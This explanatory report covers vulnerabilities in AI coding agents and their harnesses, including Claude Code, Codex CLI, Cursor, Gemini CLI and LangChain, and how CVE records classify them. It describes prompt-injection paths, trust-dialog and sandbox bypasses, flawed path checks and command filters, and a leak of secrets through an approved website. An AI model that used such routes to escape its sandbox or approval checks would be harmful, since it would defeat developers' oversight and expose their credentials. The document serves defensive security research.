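The flaw involved hooks, which a project's settings file can set to run a command as soon as a session starts. Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a hook that opened the calculator, a standard harmless test, and accepted the trust dialog. The calculator opened at once. They had expected another prompt, because the dialog said Claude Code might execute files "with your permission" and Claude Code asks before it runs shell commands in a normal session. Anthropic's fix, in place by 26 August, was a more explicit warning in the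 dialog. Anthropic also published an advisory, but *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), lists the flaw with a score of 8.7 and no CVE identifier.

Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the new warning would make it much harder to persuade a user to proceed, so they looked for a way to avoid the dialog. Claude Code has settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, so that a team doesn't have to approve the same tools on every machine. A project could include these settings in its own file and so approve its own servers. When they tried this, the command ran before they could read the trust dialog, and the calculator opened on top of it. In its advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic attributes this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, to a bug in its implementation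 of the dialog. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), version 1.0.111 fixed it. Claude Code no longer starts an MCP server before the user has approved it, regardless of the project's settings.

The last of the three, CVE-2026-21852, leaked an API key instead of running a command. Claude Code sends this key, which identifies the customer's account and authorises its use, with its requests to Anthropic's servers. A project's settings file could change the address that receives those requests, so a hostile project could collect the key of anyone who started Claude Code inside it. Donenfeld and Vanunu routed the traffic through a tool that records it, and saw several requests leave, each with the full key, before they had answered the trust dialog. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) gives 2.0.65 as the fixed version, in which Claude Code makes no requests until the user has accepted the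 dialog.

ThaiCERT lists this flaw with a score of 5.3, against 8.7 for CVE-2025-59536, but it might well do more practical harm. The two hostile-command flaws compromise one developer's machine. Several API keys can share one workspace on Anthropic's platform, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone with one stolen key could add files there and read or delete existing ones, including those uploaded by other developers. The platform normally prevents users from downloading uploaded files, but the two researchers found a way around that restriction. A CVSS score rates a flaw's immediate effect, here a leak of information, and largely leaves out what an attacker can do later with the leaked key.

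The same research team found a comparable flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex (Mill and Vanunu, 2025, *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*). Codex normally reads its configuration from a folder belonging to the user. A file in the project could redirect it to a folder in the project instead, and Codex then ran the MCP server commands listed there as soon as it started. It showed no approval prompt because it treated anything in its configuration folder as coming from the user.

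Techzine reports that Check Point told OpenAI about the flaw on 7 August 2025, and that version 0.23.0 fixed it thirteen days later by preventing project files from redirecting Codex to a different configuration folder. Check Point tested the fix and confirmed that it worked. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) lists "v0.23.0 and before" as vulnerable, copying a catalogue description dated 14 April 2026, almost eight months after the fix. Given Check Point's test, the author most likely meant only versions before 0.23.0. A scanner that followed the wording would flag the fixed version as vulnerable.

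In all these cases the hostile file acted before the model had read any of it, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attacks. The Codex fix removes the redirection whether or not the user is paying attention. The Claude Code fixes ensure that the user decides first, but a user who accepts the trust dialog without looking at the project's settings may still start a hostile command or send a key to the wrong address. Anthropic told Check Point that it planned to add more granular controls in the following months. Until then, protection depended on the user's answer to a single question about the whole folder.

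### Older features that an agent can trigger

Some attacks on coding agents use editor features that are older than the agents. JSON is a common text format for structured data, and a JSON file can include the web address of a schema, a second file that describes which entries the first should contain. Many editors download the schema automatically to point out mistakes. If an agent writes the JSON file, an attacker who has planted text in the project can get the agent to use an address on the attacker's server and include private data in that address. The editor then sends that data to the attacker when it requests the schema.

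Cursor had this automatic download feature switched on by default, and CVE-2025-49150 covers the leak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025) lists the severity as 5.9 and the fixed version as 0.51.0. The record locates the flaw in the default setting, so the natural fix is to switch automatic downloads off, at some loss of convenience for users. The description also assumes that "a prompt injection attack already succeeded", so it concerns what a compromised model should be able to reach.

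CVE-2026-26268 has the same structure, with Git in place of the schema download. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to a project, keeps its settings in a hidden folder inside the project. These can include Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as when a developer saves a set of changes. (Claude Code's hooks are a separate feature with a similar purpose.) According to MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), Cursor's sandbox did not properly protect these settings, so an agent under an attacker's influence could write a hook from inside the sandbox that Git would later run outside it. The sandbox restricted the agent's own commands as intended, but it did not restrict Git when Git ran the hook.

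Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5. The record, published on 13 February 2026, gives it a score of 8.1 and classes it as missing authorisation. The natural fix is to stop the sandboxed agent from writing to Git's settings, which works whether or not the model has followed a planted instruction.

*Cursor's AI Agent Executes Malicious Git Hooks* (alexreed, 2026), a later post on a personal blog, describes a somewhat different attack, citing findings that the security company Novee published on 28 April 2026. The project the developer downloaded already contained the malicious hooks, and the agent triggered them by running Git commands. Blocking writes to Git's settings would not obviously stop this, because the attacker has done the writing in advance. According to both the post and the record, version 2.5 contains the fix, so either that version changed more than the record describes, or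 the two accounts emphasise different parts of one attack.

### IDEsaster

Marzouk spent six months studying how many of these older features an agent could misuse. He examined AI-powered IDEs (integrated development environments, meaning code editors with tools for building and testing software) and assistants that plug into them, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had received CVE identifiers. He called the collection IDEsaster.

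Marzouk's attacks all combine three steps. Planted text takes control of what the model does. The agent then makes a tool call that needs no approval, such as reading a file or writing one in the workspace. That call triggers a legitimate editor feature, which leaks data or runs a command. Earlier attacks on coding agents had mostly relied on a faulty tool or on changes to the agent's own configuration, while Marzouk's used features of the underlying editor that were working as designed.

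The Hacker News lists the products affected by three of these attacks:

| Editor feature | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Roo Code | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic download of a JSON schema | Affected, no CVE | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-53097 | Junie (CVE-2025-58335); Kiro (no CVE) |
| Editor settings that name a program to run | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-54130 | CVE-2025-53536 | Zed (CVE-2025-55012) |
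| Workspace files that override the settings of several folders | CVE-2025-64660 | CVE-2025-61590 | CVE-2025-58372 | None listed |

Claude Code was also open to the first two attacks in the table, and Anthropic answered with a security warning.

One feature could expose so many products because most of them share an editor. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified copies of VS Code, while Copilot, Roo Code and Cline run inside it as extensions. Some VS Code settings hold the location of a helper program, such as one that checks PHP code for errors. An attacker who gets an agent to change that location can make the editor start a different program. The vendors inherited this behaviour with the editor, and Marzouk argues that they all "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". They considered what their own tools could do, but assumed that long-standing editor features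 were safe.

Shared code is only part of the explanation, since Zed is a separate editor and Junie comes from JetBrains, which makes its own editors. These companies independently chose to let the agent write workspace files without asking, in editors that act on some of those files. According to The Hacker News, the attacks on editor settings and workspace files depend on automatic approval of writes, which was the default for workspace files.

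The count of 24 identifiers is therefore a better measure of how many products needed repair than of how many different flaws Marzouk discovered. The ten in the table come from just three editor features. Separate identifiers still make sense, because a fix in Cursor does not protect Roo Code users. One identifier can also cover more than one discovery. CVE-2025-53773 covers both Embrace The Red's use of the Copilot settings file to switch off approval prompts and Marzouk's use of it to change the location of a program.

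Marzouk told The Hacker News that his most surprising finding was that several of the attacks worked on every AI IDE he tested. This is strong evidence of a shared design weakness, although it comes from one researcher's demonstrations and does not show how often anyone has used the attacks. The CVE records for several of the flaws support his findings, as do separate discoveries by Check Point and Embrace The Red. According to Resilient Cyber, a security podcast that interviewed him about the study, Marzouk works at Microsoft, which owns Copilot. He has some professional distance from the other companies he criticised.

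The vendors could interrupt each attack at the model, at the unapproved write, or at the editor's response. Cursor's repair for new settings files interrupted the unapproved write, and its repair for schema downloads interrupted the editor's response. Both repairs hold with any language model, even one that follows every planted instruction it reads, so the records list versions of Cursor rather than versions of a model.

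VS Code has thousands of extensions, and any of them can add a setting that names a program to run, so a vendor that protects sensitive files one at a time must notice each new case before an attacker does. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives an example. Microsoft fixed the flaw involving Copilot and the editor's settings file in August, and on 20 November it published CVE-2025-64660, which Marzouk's study links to workspace files. A sandbox around the agent's commands would not necessarily help, because the editor starts the helper program itself, outside the sandbox, much as Git ran the hook in Cursor.

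Vendors could instead require approval for every write or run the whole editor in a sandbox. Requiring approval would stop all attacks that depend on silent changes to settings, but it would constantly interrupt developers, and many would probably turn the prompts off. A sandbox would contain a hostile helper program without prompting the user, but developers would have to give the sandbox access to the compilers, credentials and networks their projects need, and an attacker inside it could use those too.

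Marzouk recommends that vendors give agents' tools the fewest privileges that will work and run commands in a sandbox. He advises developers to use AI editors only with trusted projects, and to check web pages for hidden instructions before giving them to an agent. This check is hard because some of the planted text he describes consists of characters that a person cannot see. He also thinks the problem extends beyond editors. In the same month, the security company Aikido showed that attackers could use planted text to misuse agents connected to GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. According to Marzouk, connecting an agent to an existing application creates new risks because its designers had not expected an agent to use its features.

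## Errors in path checks, command filters and isolation, and incomplete repairs

Most of the flaws described so far arose because the harness had no check at the point where a hostile file took effect. In a second family, the harness has a check, but it tests a condition that is only close to the intended one, such as whether a file's path begins with certain characters. The attacker looks for a case where the two conditions give different answers.

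### Paths compared as text

A path is text that gives a file's location. One file can have many paths, because operating systems accept shortcuts, links and, on some machines, different capitalisation. A program should therefore convert each path to its canonical form, the one full path with no shortcuts or links, before comparing it with another.

Claude Code is supposed to keep the agent inside the folder where the user started it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), versions below 0.2.111 enforced this limit by prefix matching, which tests whether the requested file's path begins with the folder's path. If the user started the agent in a folder called "shop", files in a neighbouring folder called "shop-backup" would pass that test. Claude Code should have tested whether the file's canonical path lay inside the folder, and Cybersecurity News reports that Anthropic's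 repair does so. To use the flaw, an attacker needed planted text in the model's context and a neighbouring folder whose name began with the original folder's name, or a way to create one.

Cursor's check on sensitive files had a similar fault, CVE-2025-59944. Cursor recognised a protected file, such as the one that lists MCP servers, by a case-sensitive comparison of its path with a stored pattern. Windows and macOS normally ignore case in file names, so Cursor treated a path with the case of one letter changed as an ordinary file, while the operating system opened the protected one. Cursor should have checked which file the operating system would open. According to Lakera, the AI security company that found the flaw, Cursor 1.7 normalises paths and ignores case when it compares them. MITRE lists the flaw with a score of 8.1.

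In 2026 the network security company Cato Networks found two more flaws in Cursor and named them DuneSlide. Both let a hijacked agent escape the sandbox around its commands, and SecurityWeek gives both a score of 9.8. One, CVE-2026-50549, involved symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. Before writing to a path, Cursor converted it to canonical form to confirm that the target was inside the workspace. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) explains that when the conversion failed, for instance because the target did not exist yet, Cursor fell back on the original path. That path began inside the workspace, so Cursor wrote the file to the link's target without asking for approval.

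The programmers chose the right test but mishandled the case where it returned no result. Security engineers want a check to "fail closed", meaning that an error counts as a refusal, but Cursor's check failed open. The harness should have written only after a successful conversion, and otherwise refused or shown an approval prompt.

The other DuneSlide flaw, CVE-2026-50548, lay in how Cursor set the sandbox's limits. The sandbox let each command write to its working directory, the folder in which the command runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) describes how the agent could choose that folder through a parameter of the tool call. The sandbox correctly checked that each write fell inside the working directory, but the harness failed to check first that the working directory was inside the project. A hijacked agent could therefore name a folder elsewhere on the machine and write there. INCIBE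 gives the example of overwriting the helper program that starts the sandbox, after which later commands would run without a sandbox.

Cursor first rejected the reports of both flaws. According to Cato Networks (2026), Cursor's security team reopened them after an escalation. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April 2026.

### Command filters and the shell

Claude Code runs some shell commands without an approval prompt because they look harmless, such as "echo", which prints the text that follows it. According to *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025), an advisory in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, an error in how Claude Code parsed commands in versions below 1.0.20 allowed an echo command to bypass the prompt and trigger an untrusted command. This flaw is CVE-2025-54795. Claude Code in effect tested whether the line looked like a harmless echo command, when it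 should have tested whether everything the shell would run from that line was harmless.

According to Cybersecurity News, the repair sanitises input better and validates commands in more detail. Anthropic delivered it through automatic updates and, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), forced all users of versions before 1.0.24 to update. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw.

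A list of permitted commands fails easily in this setting because a shell reads each line as a small program, rather than simply starting the program named first. Some characters separate commands, while others insert one command's output into another, send output to a file, or replace a name with a stored value. Quotation marks can switch off these meanings, and the rules differ between shells. A filter that judges a line by its text has to parse it the same way the shell will, and any disagreement may let a command through.

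A stricter filter could send every line that contains a special character to the approval prompt, but developers often combine commands, so many of those lines would be legitimate. It would also miss harmful commands without special characters. Many common programs have options that start another program or write to a file, and a filter that permits a program by name permits those options too.

The effect of a command can also depend on the shell's current directory. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed a flaw of this kind as CVE-2026-25722, with a score of 7.7. According to OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026), Claude Code did not properly validate a change of directory when a write to a protected folder followed it. A relative path refers to one file before the change and another after it, so the harness has to track the current directory as well as check the command's text.

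The harness can avoid part of this problem by bypassing the shell and passing the operating system a program name and a separate list of arguments. A parameterised query similarly separates a database command from the user's data. Shell characters in an argument then have no special meaning. However, the agent can no longer combine commands in one line, and the harness must still account for programs with dangerous options.

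### An approved website that could carry data out

Claude Code's WebFetch tool downloads web pages for the model to read. It normally shows an approval prompt for a new site, but Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and data. According to the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Anthropic had approved the bare hostname, huggingface.co, so every page on the site passed the check, including pages an attacker had put there. The requests also passed when the user had restricted which tools the agent could use.

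Downloading a page can leak data. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, and an attacker can see the effect of those requests on their own repository. An agent following planted instructions could use these requests to signal secrets to the attacker, such as the contents of files on the developer's machine. Claude Code checked whether the site was on the approved list, when it should have checked whether the particular address belonged to someone the user had reason to trust.

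Red Hat's security page *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the flaw to a missing restriction on paths and lists versions 0.2.54 to 2.1.162 as affected. The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), classifies it as a permissive list of allowed inputs. A repair can limit the approval to particular pages or remove the site from the list, so that the user decides.

The same WebFetch check had already needed one repair. According to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), published in February, Claude Code recognised trusted domains by how an address started (CVE-2026-24052). The end of a domain name determines who owns it, so a stranger could register a domain that began with a trusted one. In CVE-2026-54316, Claude Code identified the site correctly but wrongly trusted everything on it.

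### Isolation that starts too late

The sandbox in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, started too late to help. Companies often run such agents in headless mode, without a person at the keyboard, inside continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change to a project. According to *Gemini CLI*, the security company Corgea's copy of Google's advisory, the agent in headless mode automatically trusted the project folder and loaded configuration and environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) from it.

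According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the part of Gemini CLI that launches the sandbox did not properly neutralise values from a project file before using them in an operating-system command. An outsider could supply a file with hostile values, and the attacker's command would run on the host machine before the sandbox existed and before the model had done anything. Novee (2026) describes the exploit as deterministic. The record credits Elad Meged of Novee and Devansh Batham.

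When no person was present, Gemini CLI proceeded as if someone had approved the folder. It should have checked whether somebody responsible for the workflow had done so. Google changed the trust mechanism accordingly in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub Action. The Hacker News (2026) reports that anyone who runs the tool in headless mode without folder trust must now review the workflow and configure trust by hand. Google called this a breaking change, one that could stop existing workflows from running.

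The same update fixed a command filter. Operators could restrict which tools the agent used, but Gemini CLI did not enforce one such restriction at execution time. The list of permitted commands may have been sound, but the harness failed to apply it.

INCIBE scores CVE-2026-12537 at 10.0 under CVSS version 4 and 7.8 under version 3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) scores Claude Code's echo flaw at 8.7 under version 4 and 9.8 under version 3. Which flaw looks more urgent therefore depends on the CVSS version a security team uses.

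### Limits enforced by the operating system

Path checks and command filters try to predict from text what a program will do. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles the actual request to open a file or make a network connection. By then the shell has interpreted the command, and the kernel itself follows any links and determines which file a path refers to, so no other program will interpret the path differently afterwards. Kernel limits can also cover every program that a command starts, directly or indirectly. In the echo case, the filter's mistake would have done much less harm if the command had run in a correctly configured sandbox, because it could have reached only the permitted files and addresses.

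The flaws above are a small sample, but they support this view, since none required an attacker to defeat the kernel. In CVE-2026-50548, Cursor gave the sandbox the wrong limits. In CVE-2026-50549, the write went through Cursor's own file-writing code, which apparently ran outside the sandbox, so only the path check could have stopped it. In Gemini CLI, the hostile command ran before the sandbox started. In the Cursor flaw involving Git's settings, Git ran the attacker's script outside the sandbox. Kernels have vulnerabilities too, and attackers may prefer an easier route, so the absence of kernel bugs from this list doesn't mean that sandboxes can't be broken.

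The operating system also cannot make up for a policy the vendor failed to write, because it enforces only the limits on files and addresses that someone has specified. It would not have stopped the leak through Hugging Face if the network rules had allowed connections to that site, because the hostile requests went to the same host as the legitimate ones.

### When a repair leaves the weakness in place

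An incomplete fix is a patch that stops the reported attack but leaves the same weakness reachable another way. Cursor's protection of sensitive files is an example. Cursor stopped its agent from creating settings files without approval, but researchers got past the check by changing the capitalization of file names. On 3 October 2025, the day this flaw became public, Cursor also had a separate advisory for a bypass in its command-line agent. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database, describes that bypass as an overwrite of sensitive files too. CVE-2025-64108 followed a month later, and its title in GCVE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) refers to "NTFS Path Quirks". NTFS, the usual file system on Windows, accepts several unusual spellings of a file's name, and ignoring case handles only one kind of alternative spelling.

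A more complete repair would use the operating system to find which file a path leads to, then compare that file with the protected files instead of comparing names. Even this needs care when a file does not exist yet, as the symbolic-link flaw in DuneSlide showed.

Rule 4.2.8 of the CVE Program covers residual insecurity, the weakness that remains after a fix. The test of whether two flaws are independently fixable suggests that the remaining weakness needs its own identifier, because the vendor has already repaired the original route and needs a further patch for the other. Scanners also need the new identifier, because if a vendor filed the bypass under the old one without changing its list of affected versions, anyone who had installed the first patch would appear safe. Cursor's flaws received separate identifiers, so a scanner can report that version 1.7 is protected against one of them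 but not another.

### Repeated patches in Claude Code

Meged gave the fullest account of such a sequence at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. He had tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, using the vendors' default configurations. In this setting, an agent reads a bug report or proposed change before any person does, runs some commands and may post the results publicly. It also has access to secrets, such as the token that lets the workflow change the repository.

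In an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged called prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". He said the vulnerabilities were in the harness and in how one of its decisions fed into the next. In Claude Code's workflow, the harness approved a command because the command only read data, and a later step published the output by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they could put a secret on a public page.

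Meged reported several findings to Anthropic, which patched each one and paid him a bounty each time. Every patch changed which commands or destinations counted as safe, and this showed him where to look next. In the last round he recovered secrets without connecting to a server of his own, writing a file or leaving a log entry. That description fits the Hugging Face flaw. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Anthropic released several patches before CVE-2026-54316 received its identifier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026), a Japanese report on the same research, describes three flaws in Claude Code but gives a CVE identifier for only one.

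This account comes from one side, and Novee sells automated security testing. But Meged defended Anthropic's fixes, saying that they "weren't inadequate or lazy", that the pipeline ran dozens of checks, and that each patch closed the specific hole. The public record supports part of his account, since WebFetch had two flaws in how it treated approved sites within five months. Microsoft (2026) separately reported in June that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content.

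Each of Anthropic's patches blocked a particular command or web address that had passed the filter, but none stopped an agent from reading a stranger's text while holding secrets and producing output the stranger could see. Whether the patches were incomplete depends on which of these is described as the weakness. The CVE system encourages the narrower description because each record has to name a flaw that a vendor can repair independently, and bounties encourage it too. Meged said paying for each bypass was the right decision, but that it also signals that a problem is closed when the underlying exposure remains.

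He contrasted this with Google, whose advisory on Gemini CLI described its change as an update to the trust model. He wants harnesses to check again when they use something, instead of relying on a label from an earlier stage. For instance, a command marked "read-only" is no longer safe if the next stage publishes what it read. Other features also rely on labels without checking them. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), four agents fetched plugins pinned to a reviewed version without verifying that they had received that version.

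Codex reads standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. Mynavi News attributes the flaw in Codex to a mistake in the conditions under which its sandbox marks paths as read-only, which left the file writable in some cases. In a workflow with several stages, a hijacked agent could change the file during one stage, and the next stage would load the changes as trusted instructions. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. Underhill notes that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. The documentation helps them only if they read it and rebuild their workflows.

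### How far the weakness is fixable in code

None of the repairs in this section required retraining a model. A vendor can also keep a test for each bypass and run it on every later release to make sure the bypass stays fixed. Yet several of the weaknesses came back in new forms, and some are easier to remove permanently than others.

Path checks are the easiest to get right because a path leads to one file at a given moment, and the operating system can identify that file. A vendor can prevent attacks based on path spelling and links by comparing the files themselves and refusing to write when a path cannot be resolved. A link can still change between the check and the write, but a sandbox can decide whether to allow the write at the moment it happens.

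Command filters are harder to get right because they have to predict what a program will do, and no list of permitted text does that reliably. Better parsing fixes individual mistakes, but a vendor that wants to stop relying on the parser has to run each command in a sandbox and use the filter to reduce the number of approval prompts. Under the CVE rules, a bypass of the filter alone has a weaker claim to an identifier if the vendor documents the filter as a convenience and the sandbox as the security boundary.

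Leaks through permitted outputs are the hardest to eliminate. Any action that an outsider can observe may carry information, and the harness often cannot detect this from a single request. Anthropic could close the route through Hugging Face, but the next approved service might also have a visible counter, log or comment page. The reliable fix in code is to keep secrets away from any stage that reads strangers' text, or to give that stage no output an outsider can see. Both options are ordinary engineering, but they remove functions people want, such as having one agent answer bug reports in public and update the project.

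The work and disruption of a broader fix therefore help explain why vendors so often choose a narrow patch. A narrow patch usually breaks nothing, ships quickly and fixes the behavior described in the report. Google's broader change to Gemini CLI required some customers to reconfigure their workflows, but it addressed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. Vendors have less reason to impose that work on users when a reported flaw is less severe.

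Several new CVEs in one product do not by themselves show that its repairs are failing, because researchers look harder at products with bug bounties and many users. A product that nobody tests may have the same flaws but no CVE records. Meged also said that the attacks became harder to detect with each round, which suggests that the simpler routes were gone. Anthropic's patches closed the holes he reported, but none protected the secrets against the next route he found.

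## Flaws in shared agent frameworks and tool connectors

When Cursor fixed its check on settings files, the new version protected everyone who installed it. A library is code that other programs include, and each of those programs keeps running a flawed version until its own maker adopts the fix. Agent developers share a lot of this code. Frameworks supply ready-made parts of a harness, and connectors link an agent to outside tools, mostly through MCP.

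### Running code that a model wrote

LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, received a series of CVEs in 2023. Because models were poor at arithmetic, its LLMMathChain component had the model translate a question into Python code, then ran the code to get the answer. Anyone who could submit a question to the application could therefore request other code, which would run with the application's privileges. CVE-2023-29374 covers this flaw in versions up to 0.0.131.

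LangChain replaced the Python interpreter with NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, so that the component would not run any hostile code the model wrote. But NumExpr used Python's evaluation function, and according to CVE-2023-39631, an attacker could run arbitrary code through it. LangChain inherited this flaw from NumExpr in the same way that LangChain's users had inherited flaws from LangChain.

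PALChain, another component, was harder to fix because it had the model write whole programs, which a calculator could not replace. After CVE-2023-36258, LangChain checked each program for forbidden functions before running it. The check missed one of Python's ways of importing other code, and CVE-2023-44467 covers the resulting bypass. Like Claude Code's command filter, the check relied on text to predict what a program would do.

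In mid-2023 LangChain also moved PALChain and similar components into a separate package, langchain_experimental. Applications that didn't use these components no longer included their code, and scanners were less likely to flag those applications. Developers who choose to install the separate package still run code that a model wrote, so they need a sandbox.

### Stored data, login addresses and links

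CVE-2025-68664, which LangChain disclosed in December 2025, was a flaw in the framework's serialisation, the process of converting objects in memory to text so that they can be stored or sent and later rebuilt. It did not involve model-written code. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved key, but the functions that wrote the text did not escape that key when it appeared in ordinary data. The loader then treated the data as a LangChain object and built it, in some cases filling in secrets from the machine's environment variables. Some of this data can come from a model's response, so an attack could start with planted text.

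LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package by escaping the key. By default, the loader now also builds a smaller set of objects and does not read secrets from the environment unless the developer enables it. Applications that relied on the old defaults may stop working after the update until their developers change the code.

CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in mcp-remote, a small local program that relays messages between an agent and a remote MCP server. Some agents needed such a connector because they could start only local servers. If the remote server requires a login, it sends the address of the login page, and mcp-remote opens that address on the user's machine. The security company JFrog found that a hostile server could send an address that ran a command instead. The attack did not depend on the model, and the command could run as soon as the user connected.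 Version 0.1.16 fixes the flaw. Many people added mcp-remote to their agent's configuration themselves, so updating the agent would not necessarily update mcp-remote.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime that people install on their own machines and connect to their chat services and accounts. CVE-2026-25253 affects versions before 2026.1.29. In those versions, OpenClaw's control page took a server address from the link that opened it, connected to that server without asking, and sent it the user's access token. An attacker could therefore steal the token just by getting the user to open a link. The natural fix is to ask the user before connecting to a new address.

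OpenClaw received many more CVE records in 2026. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the CVE catalogue for known flaws to test a tool on, looking for ones that affected OpenClaw release 2026.3.8 and that they could reproduce on Linux. They kept those with clear consequences, such as letting an attacker run code or gain privileges, and removed duplicates with the same root cause, which left twenty. Each operator runs a separate copy of OpenClaw, so nobody can fix every copy centrally.

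### The same mistakes in unrelated agents

AgentLens, the tool that Lv and colleagues were testing, searches an agent's code for flaws and then tries to trigger them. It works in five steps:

1. It maps the agent's parts, such as its tools and memory, and records which part calls another or passes data to it.
2. It marks suspected weaknesses on the map. Some come from public reports about other agents, and some from Claude Code, which scans the source with ten sets of instructions.
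3. It marks the agent's defences, including permission checks and approval prompts.
4. It looks for paths from an input that an attacker could control to a dangerous operation, such as a shell command or a file write.
5. For each path, a language model writes a test input and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the conversation in the real agent and checks whether anything forbidden happened.

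Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo Code. It produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in about three hours and twenty minutes, and security experts then reviewed the findings by hand. The number of suspected weaknesses in an agent poorly predicted the number confirmed. Goose had 303 suspected weaknesses and Roo Code had 31, but AgentLens confirmed 12 flaws in Goose and 10 in Roo Code.

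The paper's claim that AgentLens finds 3.67 times as many vulnerabilities as the best earlier tool comes from a single application, Langflow, where AgentLens found 11 and the earlier tool found 3. The OpenClaw test is more informative. AgentLens found 15 of the 20 known flaws with no false alarms. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.6, the language model AgentLens uses, found two flaws in each of two attempts and none in another. The model may have seen the OpenClaw records in training, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that memorization does not explain the tool's success. No complete list of flaws exists for the five coding agents, so the number AgentLens missed is unknown.

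By the time of the paper, 12 of the 44 findings had CVE identifiers:

| Identifier | Agent | Flaw | Source of the hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-10174 | Aider | Skips the project's checks on new code | The request to the agent |
| CVE-2026-10175 | Aider | Passes hostile instructions from its planning model to its editing model | A README |
| CVE-2026-10176 | Aider | Writes database code that is open to SQL injection | A coding standard |
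| CVE-2026-10177 | Aider | Sends requests to an internal cloud address | A web address in a README and the task |
| CVE-2026-19058 | MetaGPT | Imports project modules without a sandbox | Planted Python modules |
| CVE-2026-19059 | MetaGPT | Reads files outside the workspace | File paths in the request |
| CVE-2026-19060 | MetaGPT | Writes insecure database code | A coding standard |
| CVE-2026-81833 | Roo Code | Follows instructions in retrieved code | Comments in a repository |
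| CVE-2026-81834 | Roo Code | Follows instructions in documentation | Comments in a README |
| CVE-2026-81835 | Roo Code | Follows instructions in tool output | A hostile MCP server |
| CVE-2026-81836 | Roo Code | Sends a login code without encryption | None |
| CVE-2026-81837 | Roo Code | Applies patches outside the workspace | File paths in a patch |

Half of the confirmed flaws in Aider, MetaGPT and Roo Code received identifiers, but none of the 20 in Goose and Cline did. Lv and colleagues say they left out details of undisclosed flaws to follow responsible disclosure, so the lack of records for Goose and Cline in this table is not evidence that those agents are safer. They give no fixed versions or dates for their reports, so readers cannot tell from their account how quickly the projects responded.

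Some of these identifiers are easier to justify than others. A patch that writes outside the workspace clearly violates a security boundary, and a path check can stop it. The case is less clear for MetaGPT, which read files that the user named. On a personal machine the user could open those files anyway, so the flaw matters mainly where several people share one agent, which Lv and colleagues include in their threat model. Aider's request to a cloud address also needed a person's approval, but Aider did not check whether the address pointed inside the cloud provider's network, where machines can often collect their own credentials.

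The two records for insecure database code resemble the planted request for a weaker password check. No permission check could stop that, although a maintainer could add a scan of the finished code. CNAs still gave both database flaws identifiers, which makes them borderline cases of what a change to the harness can fix.

### When products share one identifier

Aider and MetaGPT had the same flaw in how they handled coding standards, but they received separate identifiers because of Rule 4.2.13 of the CVE Program. Under this rule, a CNA must not assign more than one identifier to products that are vulnerable because they share the vulnerable code. If the products do not share the code, or the CNA cannot tell whether they do, it should assign different identifiers. LangChain's Python and JavaScript packages had the same serialisation flaw in separately written code, so the JavaScript package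 has its own record, CVE-2025-68665. An application that includes the Python package would share that package's identifier, CVE-2025-68664.

Under CVE Program rule 4.1.11, updating LangChain in a product does not count as a new vulnerability, and the product maker's advisory should cite the CVE identifier of the LangChain flaw. This makes the two advisories easier to connect, but the product's users still need to learn that it contains LangChain.

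Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or follows its specification, the written description of how compatible programs should behave. The number of identifiers depends on whether a secure way of using it exists:

- If a secure way exists, a CNA must assign an identifier to each known vulnerable implementation.
- If no secure way exists, a CNA must assign a single identifier.
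- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign one to each known vulnerable implementation.

Suppose a specification required every program to accept the password "1234". No program could follow it securely, so the flaw would be in the specification and get one CVE identifier. If the specification instead let each program set its own password, and three programs shipped with "1234", each would need its own identifier and fix. An untested program would have no CVE record, because the rule applies only to known cases.

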